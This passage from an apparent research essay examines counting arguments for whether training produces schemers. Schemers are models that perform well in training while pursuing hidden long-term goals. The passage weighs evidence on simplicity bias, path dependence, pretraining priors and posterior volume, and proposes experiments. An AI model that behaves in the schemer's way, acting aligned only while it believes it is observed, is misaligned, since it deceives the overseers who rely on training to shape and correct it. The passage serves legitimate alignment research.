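The success of deep learning on held-out examples refutes the assumption that all functions are equally likely, since an overfitted network would fail on them. But it can't by itself show that training avoids schemers, because a schemer by definition does well on anything it takes to be part of training. Networks with nearly equal held-out accuracy can still behave very differently, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

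Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply to the essay. Suppose Bob played golf last week, although his city has far more cinemas than golf courses. The number of venues evidently doesn't determine what Bob does, but we would still know little about where he will eat. To extend the argument from overfitting to scheming, one would have to identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it.

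Belrose and Pope suggest one such property. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would at some point have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The argument is reasonable, but researchers have measured this bias mainly on small networks and simple inputs. In a large model, a small change in the text can produce a large change in the internal representation, and a simple function of that representation could then change the output sharply.

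One participant in the discussion pointed out that astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the coin game's levels with displaced coins, yet the agent learned to seek the coin. Byrnes replied that the agent did not know it was in training. If a model does know this and has a long-term goal, performing well in training is the best way to serve almost any such goal, so extra examples would not rule those goals out.

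Whether tests can detect unintended solutions matters much more than how many there are. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ unintended solutions and each would fail at least 5 per cent of some family of tests. By the same reasoning as for guess-and-check, about 1,450 independent tests from that family would eliminate all of them with 95 per cent confidence. If the unintended solutions would instead pass every test, no number of tests would eliminate any of them.

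*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) builds a general theory of this kind. It extends a standard learning theory framework from one loss to a family of proxies for the intended objective, each with its own loss, examples and acceptable error. The aim is to determine how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest. The guarantees depend on assumptions that link the observed proxies to the unobserved ones, and that link fails for a schemer.

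### Does training follow the count?

The third premise has some support. An advantage of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, is much larger than the differences Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, which were usually within a factor of ten. But they studied small classifiers, and errors can be far larger in language models. In Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the local volume for Pythia-31M, an error of one part in 12 million in the exponent would cancel an advantage of 10³⁰, and the real error is probably much larger. We therefore can't yet use volume estimates for language models to tell which class of goals has more volume.

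The route that training takes may also matter. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two cases separately because researchers understand the biases of training poorly. Under low path dependence, training runs produce similar models whatever happens along the way, so a measure over finished models could predict the result. Under high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things affects what it becomes, and a count of finished models doesn't account for that order.

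Training a language model to pursue goals normally starts from a pretrained network, not from random weights. Gyges compares this with evolution in *Counting Arguments and AI*. A protein for seeing green is very unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is easy to reach from the protein for seeing red, which is about 96 per cent similar. Barzdukas and colleagues' result supports the comparison, because among equally rewarded policies, those that start with a higher probability gain probability faster. A goal that is rare in the pretrained model can therefore stay rare even if it belongs to a huge class of goals. But the same effect would help an unintended goal if pretraining happened to favour it.

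Carlsmith himself warns against neglecting how powerfully training can select among goals. If each step of gradient descent halves the space of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and large training runs have many more steps than that. This works only if the reward or some other bias in the steps distinguishes between the two kinds of goal. In model B, gradient descent never moves from one solution on the line to another, however many steps it takes.

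### Newer versions of the argument

Recent work has kept the first premise and changed the others. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates that premise by saying that if a model learns its own objective, it only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training need not select the intended solution even when the unintended ones fit less well. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that follows them may need a more complex solution than one that follows a crude approximation. Training could then settle on the approximation even if the aligned behaviour is the unique minimum of the expected loss.

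The free-energy formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the exceptions are so rare that the approximation raises the expected loss by only 0.0001, while its learning coefficient is lower by 100. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior gives more weight to the approximation until there are about 16.6 million examples. This version replaces the count of goals with quantities that researchers can try to estimate. It still assumes that SGD behaves like the posterior and that the simple solution has the lower coefficient, neither of which holds in general.

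In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one participant defended the older version, arguing that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the space of possible minds under almost any definition of that space, unless the definition includes very specific information. In the participant's example, some fraction of all possible weight settings in a gigantic transformer would be superintelligent, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The essay's author replied that very few of the genomes that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without difficulty.

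The reply is right that an outcome can be a small share of solutions when all are counted equally and still be likely under selection. But it doesn't show that training selects for friendly goals as reliably as evolution selected for legs. Training on human text supplies a great deal of specific information, as Gyges stresses, but a network can represent what people want without pursuing it.

### Evidence that would make the count informative

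Researchers could test whether the number of alternative goals affects which goal an agent learns. They could train many small agents on a task with one intended goal and K alternatives that fit the training data equally well, then increase K while keeping the alternatives about as complex as the intended goal. If every goal is equally likely, the share of agents with an unintended goal should be K/(K + 1), which is 50 per cent for one alternative, 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. If training favours the intended goal as strongly as a whole class of alternatives, the share should hardly change as K increases.

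A second test would estimate the volume of each kind of solution before training and compare it with how often training finds that kind. The bracket task is a good place to start because the competing rules are known. Accurate predictions there, and then in agents that plan, would give the argument the measure it now lacks. If the predictions failed, counting parameter settings would be no better than counting goals for predicting what a trained model will pursue.

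Researchers could also test the assumption of a goal slot by editing a capable agent's parameters to try to change what it pursues, then checking whether its training loss stays the same. If many different goals fit into the same network without raising the loss, Byrnes's version becomes more plausible. If nearly every edit damages the agent's skills, parameter space may not contain the supposed multitude of equally good schemers.
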